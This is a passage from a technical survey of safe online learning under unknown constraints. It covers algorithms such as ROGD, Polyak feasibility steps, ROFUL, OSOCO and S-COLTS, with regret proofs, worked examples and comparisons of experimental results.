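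4. Move from x_t in a straight line towards x̃_{t+1}, as far as the inner ball allows. This gives x_{t+1} = x_t + γ_t(x̃_{t+1} − x_t), where γ_t is at most 1.

Running gradient descent directly inside the inner ball would be just as safe, but the usual regret proof would fail. That proof requires that projection never move the learner further from the best safe action, which is guaranteed only if the set being projected onto contains that action. The best safe action is always in the outer ball but may lie outside the inner one.

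The table shows ROGD on the constraint 4x² − 1 ≤ 0 with loss −x, starting at x = 0.25 with step size η = 0.1.

| Round | Action played | Value | Slope | Inner limit | Outer limit | Next optimistic point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.0 | 0.456 | 0.541 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.51 | 2.8 | 0.482 | 0.513 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | −0.19 | 3.6 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 0.498 | −0.009 | 4.0 | just under 0.5 | just over 0.5 | just over 0.5 |

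At first, only the step size limits the learner's progress. In round 3, the optimistic point crosses the true boundary, and the played action stops at the inner limit, 0.498. Total regret is about 0.45, no matter how long the game continues.

Each pair of balls depends only on the latest reading, and ROGD discards the earlier ones. The regression methods for noisy values have to accumulate readings because each is unreliable. Here the latest reading alone describes the constraint well around the learner's next step, which is the only region where the learner needs to know it.

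### Why the regret is of order √T

The proof relies on step 4 always covering at least a fraction 1/κ of the distance to the optimistic point, where κ = L/M.

To see why, let y = x̃_{t+1} − x_t. The optimistic point lies in the outer ball, so

∇g(x_t)ᵀy + (M/2)‖y‖² ≤ −g(x_t).

Now test the point x_t + y/κ against the inner ball. Since L/κ = M, the left-hand side of that test is

g(x_t) + (1/κ)(∇g(x_t)ᵀy + (M/2)‖y‖²) ≤ (1 − 1/κ)·g(x_t) ≤ 0.

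The last inequality holds because x_t is itself safe. The point therefore passes, and γ_t is at least 1/κ.

It follows that the played action can never fall far behind. Suppose that every loss gradient has length at most G and that the gap between x_t and x̃_t is e_t. The gradient step adds at most ηG to the gap, and the projection onto the outer ball adds nothing, because x_t lies in that ball. Step 4 then closes at least a fraction 1/κ of what remains, so

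e_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/κ)(e_t + ηG).

The gap starts at zero, and this recursion keeps it below (κ − 1)ηG for the whole run.

The optimistic points themselves follow ordinary projected gradient descent. Let D be the largest distance between two actions. The standard analysis bounds their total excess loss, measured along the loss gradients, by D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. The gap costs at most another G·(κ − 1)ηG per round. Adding the two gives

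R_T ≤ (κ − ½)G²ηT + D²/(2η),

and with η = D/(G√T) the right-hand side equals κDG√T, or (L/M)DG√T.

Gradient descent with a fully known constraint has the bound DG√T, and no algorithm can improve on that order against adversarial convex losses. Not knowing the constraint therefore increases the bound by a factor of at most κ. The slack at the starting point does not appear in the bound, whereas SO-PGD may need to explore for much longer if the slack is small.

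A smaller step size would improve the constant in Hutchinson and Alizadeh's bound. They use the step size that is best when the constraint is known. Dividing it by √(2κ − 1) minimises the bound and gives √(2κ − 1)·DG√T, so the factor the proof unavoidably loses is closer to √(2κ) than to κ.

### The bound in a small experiment

In their first experiment, Hutchinson and Alizadeh ran ROGD for 100 rounds on the unit disc, with loss x₁ + x₂ in every round and the constraint 4‖x‖² + 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 2 ≤ 0. They gave the algorithm M = 1 and L = 8, so κ = 8, with D = 2 and G = √2. The regret bound is 8 × 2 × √2 × 10, or about 226. The losses of any two actions on the disc differ by at most DG, about 2.83, so no learner's regret over 100 rounds could exceed 283.

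A learner that never moved would do better than the bound promises. The starting point has a loss of 0 and the best safe action, near (−0.81, −0.31), has a loss of about −1.12, so staying put for 100 rounds gives a regret of 112. ROGD's bound falls below this alternative only after about 410 rounds. (The smaller step size would bring the bound at 100 rounds down to about 110.)

The algorithm did much better than that suggests. In the plotted run, some optimistic points lay outside the safe set, but the played actions stayed inside it as they followed the optimistic points towards the optimum. The experiment is easy in one respect, though. The constraint has a second derivative of exactly 8 in every direction, so the inner ball coincides with the true safe set from the first round and only the outer ball is loose.

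A second experiment used ten random quadratic constraints and losses that changed every round, with horizons from 100 to 50,000 rounds. ROGD was given only the range of the curvature, 1 to 20, while the comparison algorithm, ordinary gradient descent, was given the whole constraint. Average regret per round appeared to go to zero for both, and Hutchinson and Alizadeh later described the difference between them as small, although the bounds would have allowed a factor of 20. However, the losses were random with a steady average direction, and an adversary might exploit the gap between the played and optimistic points more effectively.

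### Replacing the gradient with d + 1 values

In each round, ROGD receives d + 1 exact numbers about the constraint, one value and the d entries of the gradient. The multi-point version, MP-ROGD, also receives d + 1 exact numbers, but all are function values, one at x_t and one at each of d actions a small distance δ away. It estimates both the loss and constraint gradients from the differences between values. Hutchinson and Alizadeh define its loss in each round as the average over the d + 1 actions and prove regret of order d√T with no violation.

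The error in the estimated constraint gradient changes the predicted constraint value by at most ½√d·L·δ·D over a distance of at most D. MP-ROGD subtracts this bound from the predicted value when it builds the outer set and adds it when it builds the inner set, so the outer set still contains the true safe set, which still contains the inner set.

To keep the d extra actions safe, the learner needs a known ball of some radius r around the starting point, taken as the origin, in which every action is safe. After each move, MP-ROGD multiplies the new action by 1 − α, which pulls it slightly towards the origin. If z is the action before shrinking, a measurement point can then be written as

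(1 − α)z + α·(δ/α)e_i,

where e_i is the i-th coordinate direction. With δ ≤ αr, the point (δ/α)e_i lies inside the known safe ball. The measurement point is then a weighted average of two safe points, and so is safe by convexity.

Shrinking the action also leaves slack to absorb the gradient error. If the slack at the origin is ε, then by convexity the constraint value at the shrunken action is at most −αε. A small enough δ keeps the error allowance well below αε, so the inner set is never empty and the learner can still move a fraction 1/κ of the way to the optimistic point.

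MP-ROGD's full bound is 2DG√(d(d/4 + κ − 1)T) + 1. For d = 2 and κ = 8, this is about 7.75·DG√T, slightly lower than ROGD's 8·DG√T. MP-ROGD has the lower bound despite its weaker signal because its step size takes κ into account. When both algorithms use their best step sizes, ROGD's constant is 3.87, exactly half of MP-ROGD's.

The factor d comes from a bound on the length of the estimated loss gradient. Each of the gradient's d entries is at most G, and the proof adds these up to get dG. The factor looks avoidable, because the same paper bounds the estimation error by ½√d·L·δ and chooses δ to make that smaller than 1/(DT). The estimate's length is therefore at most G + 1/(DT). Replacing dG with this bound in the proof, and adjusting the step size and α to match, gives a bound of about √(4κ − 3)·DG√T, which does not depend on d. So the published bounds do not show that replacing exact gradients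 with d + 1 exact values multiplies regret by d.

Hutchinson and Alizadeh tested MP-ROGD numerically on two-dimensional problems with linear losses and quadratic constraints. They compared it with an algorithm that also estimated loss gradients from several points but knew the whole constraint. The gap in average regret was large, and they suggest that the "price of safety" rises as the learner receives less information about the constraint.

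The algorithms' settings may explain part of the gap. In these runs MP-ROGD used α = 1.8/√T, so with T = 100 it pulled every new action 18 percent of the way back to the origin. At that horizon the comparison algorithm shrank its feasible set by about 2 to 10 percent, and its shrinkage fell as 1/T instead of 1/√T. At T = 50,000 MP-ROGD's pull was 0.8 percent and the comparison algorithm's shrinkage was at most 0.02 percent. The theorem would have allowed MP-ROGD an α half as large.

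The other test compared MP-ROGD with ROGD on quadratic losses chosen so that the best action lay on the boundary. ROGD had lower regret, but it also had exact loss gradients, a step size d times as large and no shrinking, so the result cannot be attributed to the constraint signal alone.

### What goes wrong without curvature

Both algorithms need M to be positive, since a guaranteed fraction of M/L is zero when M is zero. A tighter proof would not remove this failure.

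Suppose the known actions form the unit disc and the true constraint is x₂ ≤ 0, but the learner knows only that the curvature lies between 0 and 1. It starts at the origin, on the boundary, and the loss is −x₁ − x₂ in every round, so the best safe action is (1, 0). At the origin the learner observes a value of 0 and a gradient of (0, 1). The outer set is then the half of the disc with x₂ ≤ 0, which is the true safe set, and the first optimistic point is (η, 0). The inner ball has centre (0, −1) and radius 1. It touches the line x₂ = 0 only at the origin, so the learner cannot move towards the optimistic point. The optimistic point moves along the boundary to (1, 0) over later rounds, but the learner stays at the origin and its regret after T rounds is T.

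Starting with positive slack would not fully solve this. If early losses push the learner straight toward the boundary, it ends up so close that its later sideways moves are tiny.

Under strong convexity (M > 0), the outer set is a ball that also curves away from the boundary line. An optimistic point at sideways distance s must then lie at least of order Ms² inside the line, so the inner ball can cover part of the way.

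Linearity is harmful here only because the learner does not know that the constraint is linear. If it did, it could work out the whole constraint from one reading and run ordinary projected gradient descent from round 2. The hard case is a constraint that may be linear in some places and curved in others.

### Polyak feasibility steps

Hutchinson and Alizadeh left open whether ROGD's strong convexity assumption could be relaxed, then removed it in 2025 with a different algorithm that uses the same constraint signal. The new algorithm also does not require a smooth constraint. At a kink, where the gradient does not exist, it can use any subgradient, which is the slope of a plane that touches the function there and never rises above it. Several constraints can therefore be combined into one by taking their maximum.

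The algorithm first takes a gradient step on the loss and then corrects it:

y_t = x_t − η∇f_t(x_t),

x_{t+1} = y_t − [g(x_t) + s_tᵀ(y_t − x_t) + ρ]₊ · s_t/‖s_t‖².

Here s_t is the subgradient at x_t, ρ is a small buffer, and [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. If x_{t+1} falls outside a known ball of radius R that contains the safe set, the algorithm scales it back into the ball.

The bracket contains a linear prediction of the constraint value at y_t, plus the buffer ρ. If the prediction is below −ρ, the algorithm makes no correction. Otherwise it moves just far enough to bring the prediction down to −ρ. Boris Polyak proposed this step length in 1969 for minimising non-smooth functions, but here the prediction replaces the true value at y_t, which the learner does not observe.

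The buffer is necessary because a convex function lies above its tangent lines. Take the constraint 4x² − 1 ≤ 0 again, with x_t = 0.45 and y_t = 0.55. With no buffer, the correction leads to 0.503, where the constraint function is about +0.011, so the action is unsafe. With a buffer of ρ = 0.02, the correction leads to 0.497, which is safe.

Two assumptions replace curvature bounds. Subgradients have length at most G_g throughout the ball and at least σ wherever g = −ε, for some positive ε and σ. The lower bound prevents the constraint from levelling off near the boundary, so a point where g exceeds the tightened limit −ρ by v is at most v/σ from the set of actions with g ≤ −ρ.

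The lower limit is less restrictive than it may appear. Zhang (2026) points out in *Data-Dependent Regret and Polyak Corrections for Constrained Online Convex Optimization* that it follows from a bounded safe set and at least one strictly safe action. For example, if some action has a constraint value of −2ε, convexity implies that σ can be at least ε/(2R). But the learner needs numerical values for these constants to set η and ρ.

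### How the buffer keeps every round safe

ROGD certifies each move separately using the inner ball. The Polyak method is safe without constructing a pessimistic set, because errors provably cannot accumulate beyond the buffer.

Consider the distance from the current action to the tightened set, the actions with g ≤ −ρ. A Polyak step taken directly from x_t multiplies this distance by at most √(1 − σ²/G_g²). The loss step disturbs the result by at most ηG_f, where G_f bounds the length of the loss gradients. If the learner starts in the tightened set, the distance therefore stays below ηG_f/ξ, where ξ = 1 − √(1 − σ²/G_g²). Since the constraint can rise by at most G_g per unit of distance,

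g(x_t) ≤ ηG_fG_g/ξ − ρ.

Hutchinson and Alizadeh set ρ = ε/√T and η = ξε/(G_fG_g√T), which makes the right-hand side zero, so every action is certain to be safe. Earlier methods with the same signal guaranteed only that the *sum* of the constraint values was at most zero, so safe rounds could offset unsafe ones.

The loss step followed by the correction is a projection onto a half-space that contains the whole tightened set. The usual analysis of gradient descent therefore applies to any action in that set, and tightening the constraint adds at most G_fρT/σ to the regret. The total is at most

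(G_fG_gR²/(2ξε) + G_fξε/(2G_g) + G_fε/σ)·√T.

Zhang's version of the first term is four times as large, because two points in a ball of radius R can be 2R apart. The smaller figure is correct if the learner starts at the centre of the ball.

For the unknown linear constraint where ROGD stalled, the straight-line prediction is exact, so the learner can move freely along the line x₂ = −ρ. The method must start at a point with slack of at least ρ, but the required slack shrinks as T grows.

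Dropping the curvature assumption can make the constant much larger. For the quadratic constraint in ROGD's first experiment, a near-optimal choice of ε gives a Polyak bound of about 123√T, compared with 22.6√T for ROGD. The Polyak bound improves on a learner that never moves only after about 12,000 rounds. These are upper bounds, and actual regret may differ far less.

If the learner has no safe starting point, it can begin anywhere in the ball and may violate the constraint at first. A slightly smaller step size guarantees that every action is safe after on the order of log T rounds. With the constants from the paper's experiment and T = 20,000, this takes about 30 rounds. Setting ρ to zero instead lowers the regret bound to RG_f√T but allows a violation of order 1/√T in any round.

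In that experiment, the learner had random quadratic losses and had to stay inside a square. Hutchinson and Alizadeh compared their Polyak method with a 2017 algorithm by Yu, Neely and Wei that controls only the total violation. Over 30 trials at each horizon, the older algorithm had lower regret but violated the constraint, while the Polyak method committed no violations. Tightening the constraint for the older algorithm greatly reduced its violations but raised its regret.

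Zhang kept the Polyak method unchanged but tightened its regret bound by replacing the worst-case gradient length with the lengths that occur and subtracting a term for the corrections. On a ten-dimensional problem with a ball constraint and 10,000 rounds, the bound fell from 3,541 to 2,089, while the actual regret was 235. With a linear constraint, the bound fell from 3,897 to 2,239, and the actual regret was 173. The new bounds are still about ten times the actual regret. Zhang also proposes a step size that adapts to the observed gradients, with regret that depends on their total size. Choosing its parameters to make every round safe brings back a bound of order √T and requires knowing G_f in advance.

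### When the readings are noisy

Noise in the *loss* gradients would do little harm to any of these methods. In ROGD, the inner ball depends only on the constraint readings, so an inaccurate loss gradient can move the learner in a poor direction but not to an unsafe action.

Suppose the constraint readings are noisy, and the learner only knows that its prediction of the constraint is accurate to within e. It could widen the outer ball and shrink the inner one accordingly, as MP-ROGD does. To keep the guaranteed fraction of 1/κ, its action must then stay at least e(κ + 1)/(κ − 1) below the limit. With κ = 8 and e = 0.2, which is two standard deviations of the noise in the running example, that margin is about 0.26. The error doesn't shrink over time, so if the best action is on the boundary, the margin adds to regret in every round, and regret grows in proportion to T.

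MP-ROGD is even more sensitive because it divides by δ. With the constants from its first experiment and T = 10,000, the theorem requires a δ of at most 0.0000034. Just rounding the readings to six decimal places could then change an estimated slope by 0.3. The Polyak method is sensitive because its buffer is small. With ε = 0.25 and T = 10,000, the buffer is 0.0025, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is forty times as large.

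The learner could reduce the noise by repeating each action n times and averaging the measurements. This lowers the error to order 1/√n and the regret from the margin to order T/√n. However, the learner then makes only T/n moves, which raises the regret from gradient descent to order √(nT). The two sources of regret are equal at n = √T, for a total of order T^(3/4), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a fixed loss, this rough calculation corresponds to 1/ε⁴ measurements for accuracy ε, the rate Usmanova and Levy prove for convex problems with noisy values and gradients.

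Repeating actions is wasteful because ROGD discards what it learned from earlier actions. If the learner has only bounds on curvature, a reading taken far from the current action gives little information about the constraint nearby. Distant readings stay useful if the learner knows that the constraint is linear. Hutchinson and colleagues rely on linearity instead of curvature bounds, so they can work with noisy values and no gradients.

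## Noisy values reach the sqrt(T) rate for linear constraints, 2021 to 2026

SO-PGD's T^(2/3) regret comes from exploring first and then freezing its estimate of the constraint. A learner could skip the separate exploration phase if the actions it chose to keep its loss low also covered the directions that matter.

Researchers first found such methods for safe linear bandits, where the learner maximises an unknown linear reward θᵀx (a loss with its sign reversed). After playing x, it receives noisy values of the reward and of aᵀx, where a is also unknown. It must keep aᵀx ≤ b in every round, for a known positive b. The origin is the known safe action, so its slack is b.

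### More optimism in place of exploration

An optimistic learner, which favours actions whose reward might be high, may explore too little within the pessimistic set, because the best direction can look poor when the learner has certified only a small part of it as safe. In simulations in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, ordinary optimism within the pessimistic set generally led to high regret.

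One remedy is to make the learner more optimistic. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, widen the reward's confidence interval by a factor of 1 + 2/slack and leave the cost's interval unchanged. With a slack of 0.5, the factor is 5. They prove that this achieves regret of order d√T/slack, up to logarithmic factors, without a separate exploration phase.

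Their constraint is weaker than per-round safety as defined in this report. The learner chooses a probability distribution over actions, and only the distribution's expected cost must stay within the limit. If the limit is 0.2, the learner may choose an action that costs 0 or one that costs 0.4 with equal probability, even though the second action exceeds the limit.

The Safe-LTS algorithm in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* applies the constraint to each action. It adds random noise to the estimated reward vector and plays the certified action that is best under the perturbed estimate. The noise is larger than in the unconstrained version, again by an amount that depends on the slack. Regret is of order d^(3/2)·√T, up to logarithmic factors, the same as without a safety constraint. Over 10,000 rounds in four dimensions, the algorithm and a version that knew the true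 safe set had average regret of the same order.

### The scaling argument

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, treat the problem as a choice of direction, because the best safe action always lies as far out in its direction as the constraints allow. Their algorithm, ROFUL, uses the optimistic set to choose a direction and the pessimistic set to decide how far to go.

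Let w(x) = β√(xᵀV⁻¹x) be the uncertainty at x, with β and V as in the earlier regression methods. With high probability, the estimated reward and constraint value are within w(x) of their true values at every x. The optimistic set contains the actions with âᵀx − w(x) ≤ b, and the pessimistic set contains those with âᵀx + w(x) ≤ b.

1. The learner updates its estimates θ̂ and â from all readings so far.
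2. It finds the action x̃ in the optimistic set that maximises θ̂ᵀx + w(x).
3. It finds the largest γ, at most 1, for which γx̃ lies in the pessimistic set.
4. It plays x = γx̃.

In step 3, the learner can also use the bound S on the length of a. Any action no longer than b/S is safe whatever a is, so if actions have length at most 1, γ never needs to fall below b/S.

The shrinking costs little if the learner is already fairly certain about the constraint at x̃. Since x̃ is in the optimistic set, âᵀx̃ ≤ b + w(x̃), and therefore

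âᵀx̃ + w(x̃) ≤ b + 2w(x̃).

Both terms on the left shrink in proportion when the action does. Multiplying x̃ by b/(b + 2w(x̃)) brings the left-hand side down to at most b, so the shrunken action is in the pessimistic set. Hence γ ≥ b/(b + 2w(x̃)), which rearranges to γb + 2γw(x̃) ≥ b. Because γw(x̃) = w(x), this gives

1 − γ ≤ 2w(x)/b.

The learner thus gives up a fraction of the action that is at most twice the uncertainty at the played action, divided by the slack. A bound that used the uncertainty at x̃ would be less useful in the proof, because the learner takes no reading there.

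The regret in one round has two parts. Shrinking from x̃ to x loses at most ‖θ‖·2w(x)/b in reward. The other part is the amount by which the best safe action x* beats x̃. Since x* is also in the optimistic set, its reward is at most θ̂ᵀx̃ + w(x̃), which exceeds the true reward of x̃ by at most 2w(x̃). And w(x̃) = w(x)/γ is at most (S/b)·w(x). Together, the regret in the round is at most

2(‖θ‖ + S)·w(x)/b.

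It remains to add up the uncertainties. Let u_t = x_tᵀV_t⁻¹x_t, so that w(x_t) = β√u_t. Playing x_t multiplies the determinant of V by exactly 1 + u_t. The determinant starts at λ^d and cannot exceed (λ + T/d)^d after T actions of length at most 1, so the logarithms of these factors add up to at most d·log(1 + T/(λd)). For λ ≥ 1, each u_t is at most 1 and hence at most 2·log(1 + u_t), which gives the elliptical potential lemma:

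Σ u_t ≤ 2d·log(1 + T/(λd)).

A learner can therefore play very uncertain actions only a limited number of times. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ√u_t is at most √(T·Σu_t), so the total regret is at most

2(‖θ‖ + S)/b · β√(2dT·log(1 + T/(λd))).

As β itself grows like √d, this is of order d√T/b, up to logarithmic factors.

### One round in numbers

In the earlier two-dimensional example, with b = 1 and an estimate of â = (2, 2), the learner has many more readings along the first axis than along the second, so the uncertainty is 0.08 times the distance along the first axis and 0.4 times the distance along the second. If the known actions all lie on these axes, the estimate is correct, and the learner knows the reward is x₁ + 1.1x₂, then the best safe action is (0, 0.5), with a reward of 0.55.

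| Axis | Pessimistic limit | Reward there | Optimistic limit | Reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| Second | 0.417 | 0.458 | 0.625 | 0.688 |

A learner that always took the best certified action would choose the first axis. It would learn nothing more about the second axis, so its reward would never exceed 0.5, and it would lose at least 0.05 in every round.

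ROFUL compares the optimistic rewards and chooses x̃ = (0, 0.625), where the uncertainty is 0.25. The shrink factor is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.25), or two thirds, so the learner plays (0, 0.417). The uncertainty there is 0.167, and twice that is one third, which is the fraction by which the learner shrank x̃. The regret in this round is about 0.09.

The new reading reduces the uncertainty along the second axis. If the estimate stays at (2, 2), the pessimistic limit there rises to 0.433 after one round and 0.443 after two. The certified reward on the second axis is then 0.488, which is higher than on the first. The learner explored the second axis without an exploration phase because that axis looked better under the optimistic set.

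### Fixed and adaptive optimism

The same argument explains why widening the reward interval works. The best safe action x* may not be certified, but x* scaled by b/(b + 2w(x*)) is. If the learner multiplies its reward uncertainty by κ = 1 + 2S_θ/b, where S_θ bounds the length of θ, the optimistic reward of this scaled action is at least the true reward of x*.

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh prove a √T regret bound for this rule with the constraint applied to every action. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* earlier tested a version with the same factor and found an instance where it did not seem to achieve √T regret. Given the later proof, this apparent failure was probably due to large constants, the horizon of 10,000 rounds or the simplified norms used in the simulation.

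The learner must choose κ in advance from worst-case bounds, whereas ROFUL's shrink factor depends on the data. In 30 simulated problems with b between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower average regret than the fixed rule. With b between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, and the fixed rule's regret varied less between runs. ROFUL therefore seems to have an advantage only when the constraint is not too restrictive.

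### How much of the √T comes from the constraint

Noisy rewards alone force regret of order √T. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* gives the classical worst-case lower bound for linear bandits as order (d − 1)√T, for d ≥ 2 and T ≥ (d − 1)². The bound holds even if the constraints are inactive, so even a signal that revealed the whole constraint before the first round could not improve on this rate for safe linear bandits.

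*Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) shows that a noisy constraint signal can force the √T rate even when the reward is known. Its construction is close to the running example. After 10,000 readings near x = 0.5, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the standard error of a is 0.002. The learner cannot reliably distinguish a = 2 from a = 2.002, for which the boundary is at 0.4995. To be safe in both cases, it must give up about 0.0005 per round, or 5 in total. Over T rounds, the same calculation gives about 0.05√T.

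An unknown constraint adds regret even in problems that would be easy if the constraint were known. When the known safe set is a polytope and its best corner is clearly better than the others, optimistic methods can achieve regret of order log²T. If the constraint is unknown, the learner is also uncertain where that corner is. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh find the same pattern when one direction is clearly better than the rest. If the learner knows the size of the reward gap, a variant of ROFUL can identify the best direction in a number of rounds polylogarithmic in T. Learning how far to go in that direction still adds regret of order √T/b, but the leading term no longer depends on d.

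A learner that may violate the constraint slightly can move the √T term from its regret to its constraint violation. Chen and colleagues play the optimistic action without shrinking it. Under a mild condition on the best corner, their regret is of order log²T, counting only rounds with less reward than the best safe action, and their hard violation is of order √T. A learner that must be safe in every round cannot avoid the √T term in its regret.

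The effect of the slack on regret is less settled. For K separate actions with no linear structure, Pacchiano and colleagues prove an upper bound of order √(KT)/slack and a lower bound of order √(KT) or 1/slack², whichever is larger. Ignoring constants, with K = 4, a slack of 0.01 and a million rounds, the upper bound is 200,000 and the lower bound is 10,000. A small slack must therefore add regret in the early rounds, but these bounds don't establish whether the √T term must also be divided by the slack.

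### OSOCO: losses chosen by an adversary

Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh applied the scaling argument to SO-PGD's problem, in which an adversary chooses the convex losses. The learner sees each loss function in full after the round. It also observes the vector Ax plus random error, with one entry for each of the n linear constraints Ax ≤ b.

The assumptions are those of SO-PGD:

- The known action set is convex and bounded, and the loss gradients have length at most G.
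- The learner knows b and a bound S on the length of each row of A.
- The noise has mean zero given the past and light (sub-Gaussian) tails.
- The origin is safe with slack b_min > 0. If the learner knows a different safe action and the constraint values there, it can shift the coordinates.

In linear bandits, the learner needs only one good action from the optimistic set per round. Here it needs an online algorithm with low regret over that set, which is difficult because the set changes as readings arrive and is generally not convex. In the numerical example, without the restriction to the axes, (0.521, 0) and (0, 0.625) are both in the optimistic set because each is safe under some candidate constraint. Their midpoint is not in the set because it is unsafe under every candidate.

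The algorithm, Optimistically Safe OCO (OSOCO), handles the changes by working in phases. It keeps both sets fixed until the determinant of V has doubled, which happens at most about 4d·log T times. Within each phase, an online method that tolerates non-convex sets chooses a point x̃ in the optimistic set. OSOCO then shrinks x̃ into the pessimistic set, as ROFUL does, and plays the result. Shrinking preserves the direction of x̃, so the reading gives information about the direction the online method chose. Projecting x̃ onto the nearest certified action would also be safe, but could change that direction.

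The regret again has two parts. If D/2 bounds the length of actions, shrinking costs at most DG(1 − γ) per round, and the potential lemma bounds the sum. Using sets that are slightly out of date adds only a constant factor. The other part is the regret of the proposals, which is small because the optimistic set contains the best safe action. For a suitable online method, such as a version of the Hedge algorithm, the total is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, and every action is safe, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. (Sridharan and Yoo reach the same √T rate through a general regression method.)

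This improves on SO-PGD's T^(2/3) rate. The loss signal is very different from that in linear bandits, where the learner receives only a noisy number, but the constraint part of the proof is almost identical.

The regret bound has large constants. For the running example with a million rounds and δ = 0.05, its first term alone is about 433,000, whereas staying at x = 0.25 every round would give a regret of only 250,000. With ideal proposals, the algorithm's actual regret would be roughly 10,000. This is higher than the earlier estimate of 200 because that estimate used intervals of two standard deviations, while the theorem uses a radius β of about 8.4. About 0.4 of that radius comes from the noise and the rest from the regularisation term √λ·S.

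### Safety in expectation and computation

OSOCO can also guarantee that the expected constraint value stays within the limit in every round, by tightening each constraint by b_min/T and reducing δ to order 1/T. If the confidence sets fail, the violation is bounded, and failure is so unlikely that the tightening offsets it on average. The tightening adds only a constant to the total regret. With these settings, all the actions are also safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

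Searching a non-convex set can take a very long time in high dimensions. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh therefore propose a version that slightly enlarges the optimistic set into a union of 2d convex pieces. It runs gradient descent on each piece and uses Hedge to choose among them. This requires 2d projections per round and raises the regret to order d^(3/2)·√T.

In a small simulation with 30 trials, the 2017 algorithm of Yu, Neely and Wei had the lowest regret but violated the constraint substantially. OSOCO had the second-lowest regret, below that of SO-PGD. It had no violations when the constraint was fixed.

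*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) further reduces the computation for safe linear bandits. Safe-LTS perturbs only the reward and still optimises over the pessimistic set, whose boundary is curved because of the square root in w(x). The paper's algorithm, S-COLTS, also perturbs the constraint estimates, so each round needs only a linear program when the known action set is a polytope. Because the solution may be unsafe, the learner then scales it towards the known safe action.

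S-COLTS must coordinate its perturbations, so it draws one random vector, adds it to the reward estimate and subtracts it from every row of the constraint estimate. With constant probability, the true best action is then feasible in the perturbed problem and its perturbed reward is at least its true reward. Independent perturbations would all have to be favourable at once. With ten constraints and a probability of 1/4 for each, that would happen only about once in a million draws.

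| Method | Loss signal | Regret for fixed slack | Main computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROFUL | noisy value | d√T | non-convex search |
| Safe-LTS | noisy value | d^(3/2)·√T | convex program with curved constraints |
| S-COLTS | noisy value | d^(3/2)·√T | linear program |
| OSOCO | whole function | d√T | non-convex search |
| OSOCO, efficient version | whole function | d^(3/2)·√T | 2d projections |

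All five methods receive noisy constraint values and keep every action safe with high probability. The bounds in three of the rows have an extra √d because those methods are designed to be easier to compute, not because their signal is weaker.

Gangrade and Saligrama also express the effect of the slack more precisely, with a regret bound that contains the factor 1 + (reward gap)/slack. The reward gap is how much worse the known safe action is than the best one. In the running example this factor is 1.5 for every starting action below 0.5, because the gap and the slack shrink together. A bound with 1/slack alone would become very large for starting actions close to the best one.

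### Quantum access to the signal

If the √T rate comes from averaging noise, a learner that averages faster should have lower regret. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, from November 2026, confirms this for feedback produced by a reversible quantum circuit. The learner chooses an ordinary action, and each query prepares a superposition of all the readings that action might produce. The learner can also run the circuit backwards.

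With quantum mean estimation, the error after n queries shrinks roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n. In the running example, a margin of 0.1/t instead of 0.1/√t would reduce the earlier total from 200 to about 1.4. The paper's algorithm, based on S-COLTS, keeps every action safe with high probability, and its regret grows only polylogarithmically with T. If the learner receives an ordinary sample instead, quantum processing between rounds does not help, and the √T lower bound applies.

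Regret can still grow as the slack shrinks, despite the faster averaging. Even with this quantum access and a known slack, safety can force regret of order min(T, 1/slack) times the reward gap of the known safe action. The method also works only for problems where such a circuit exists, such as a simulation of qubit readout on a quantum computer. It does not apply to medical treatment, because a doctor cannot query a patient's reaction in superposition.

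The paper also considers queries in a superposition of *actions*, with an exact safe-or-unsafe label measured after each query. An "unsafe" result ends the run. Such labels are useless to an ordinary cautious learner, but this learner can put a small amplitude on an uncertain action. The chance of an "unsafe" result is the square of that amplitude, while the effect on the quantum state builds up in proportion to the amplitude. A hundred queries with amplitude 0.01 can therefore have a substantial combined effect at a total risk of about 1 percent. The algorithm uses the label to optimise over the true safe set without estimating A. Its regret up to termination is again polylogarithmic in T, with a term that grows as 1/ε, where ε is the permitted probability of an "unsafe" result over the whole run.

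## A general theory of constraint signals, 2024 to 2025

Each method so far has a proof specific to its own signal, but Sridharan and Yoo cover many signals with a single algorithm. Their learner knows how the signal's distribution depends on the constraint value, but not the value itself. The regret bound is a sum of terms, only one of which directly measures how informative the signal is, so we can separate problems where a better signal would lower regret from those where it would not.

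Actions can come from any set, and g can belong to any known class of functions with values between −1 and 1. An adversary chooses losses between 0 and 1 and reveals each loss function in full after the round. The learner may also see a context before each action, such as a patient's age, that affects the action's loss and safety.

### From signals to a version space

The learner passes each signal to an online regression oracle, a routine that predicts the constraint value at every action played. If ẑ_t is the prediction in round t, the oracle must satisfy

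Σ (ẑ_t − g(x_t))² ≤ R_reg

with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever actions the learner plays. For noisy values, R_reg is of order log N for a class of N functions and d·log T for linear functions in d dimensions, so the average squared error goes to zero.

The oracle's training loss depends on the signal. For noisy values, it is the squared difference between the prediction and the reading. For random safe-or-unsafe labels, it is the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the observed label. For the earlier logistic label, which is "unsafe" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), a prediction of −0.5 has a loss of 0.97 if the label is "unsafe" and 0.47 if it is "safe". The oracle thus turns binary labels into predictions on the same scale as g, and the rest of the algorithm is identical for both signals.

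The version space in round t contains every candidate g′ that stays close to the earlier predictions:

Σ_{s<t} (g′(x_s) − ẑ_s)² ≤ R_reg.

The true g passes this test whenever the oracle meets its guarantee. The pessimistic and optimistic sets follow from the version space as before.

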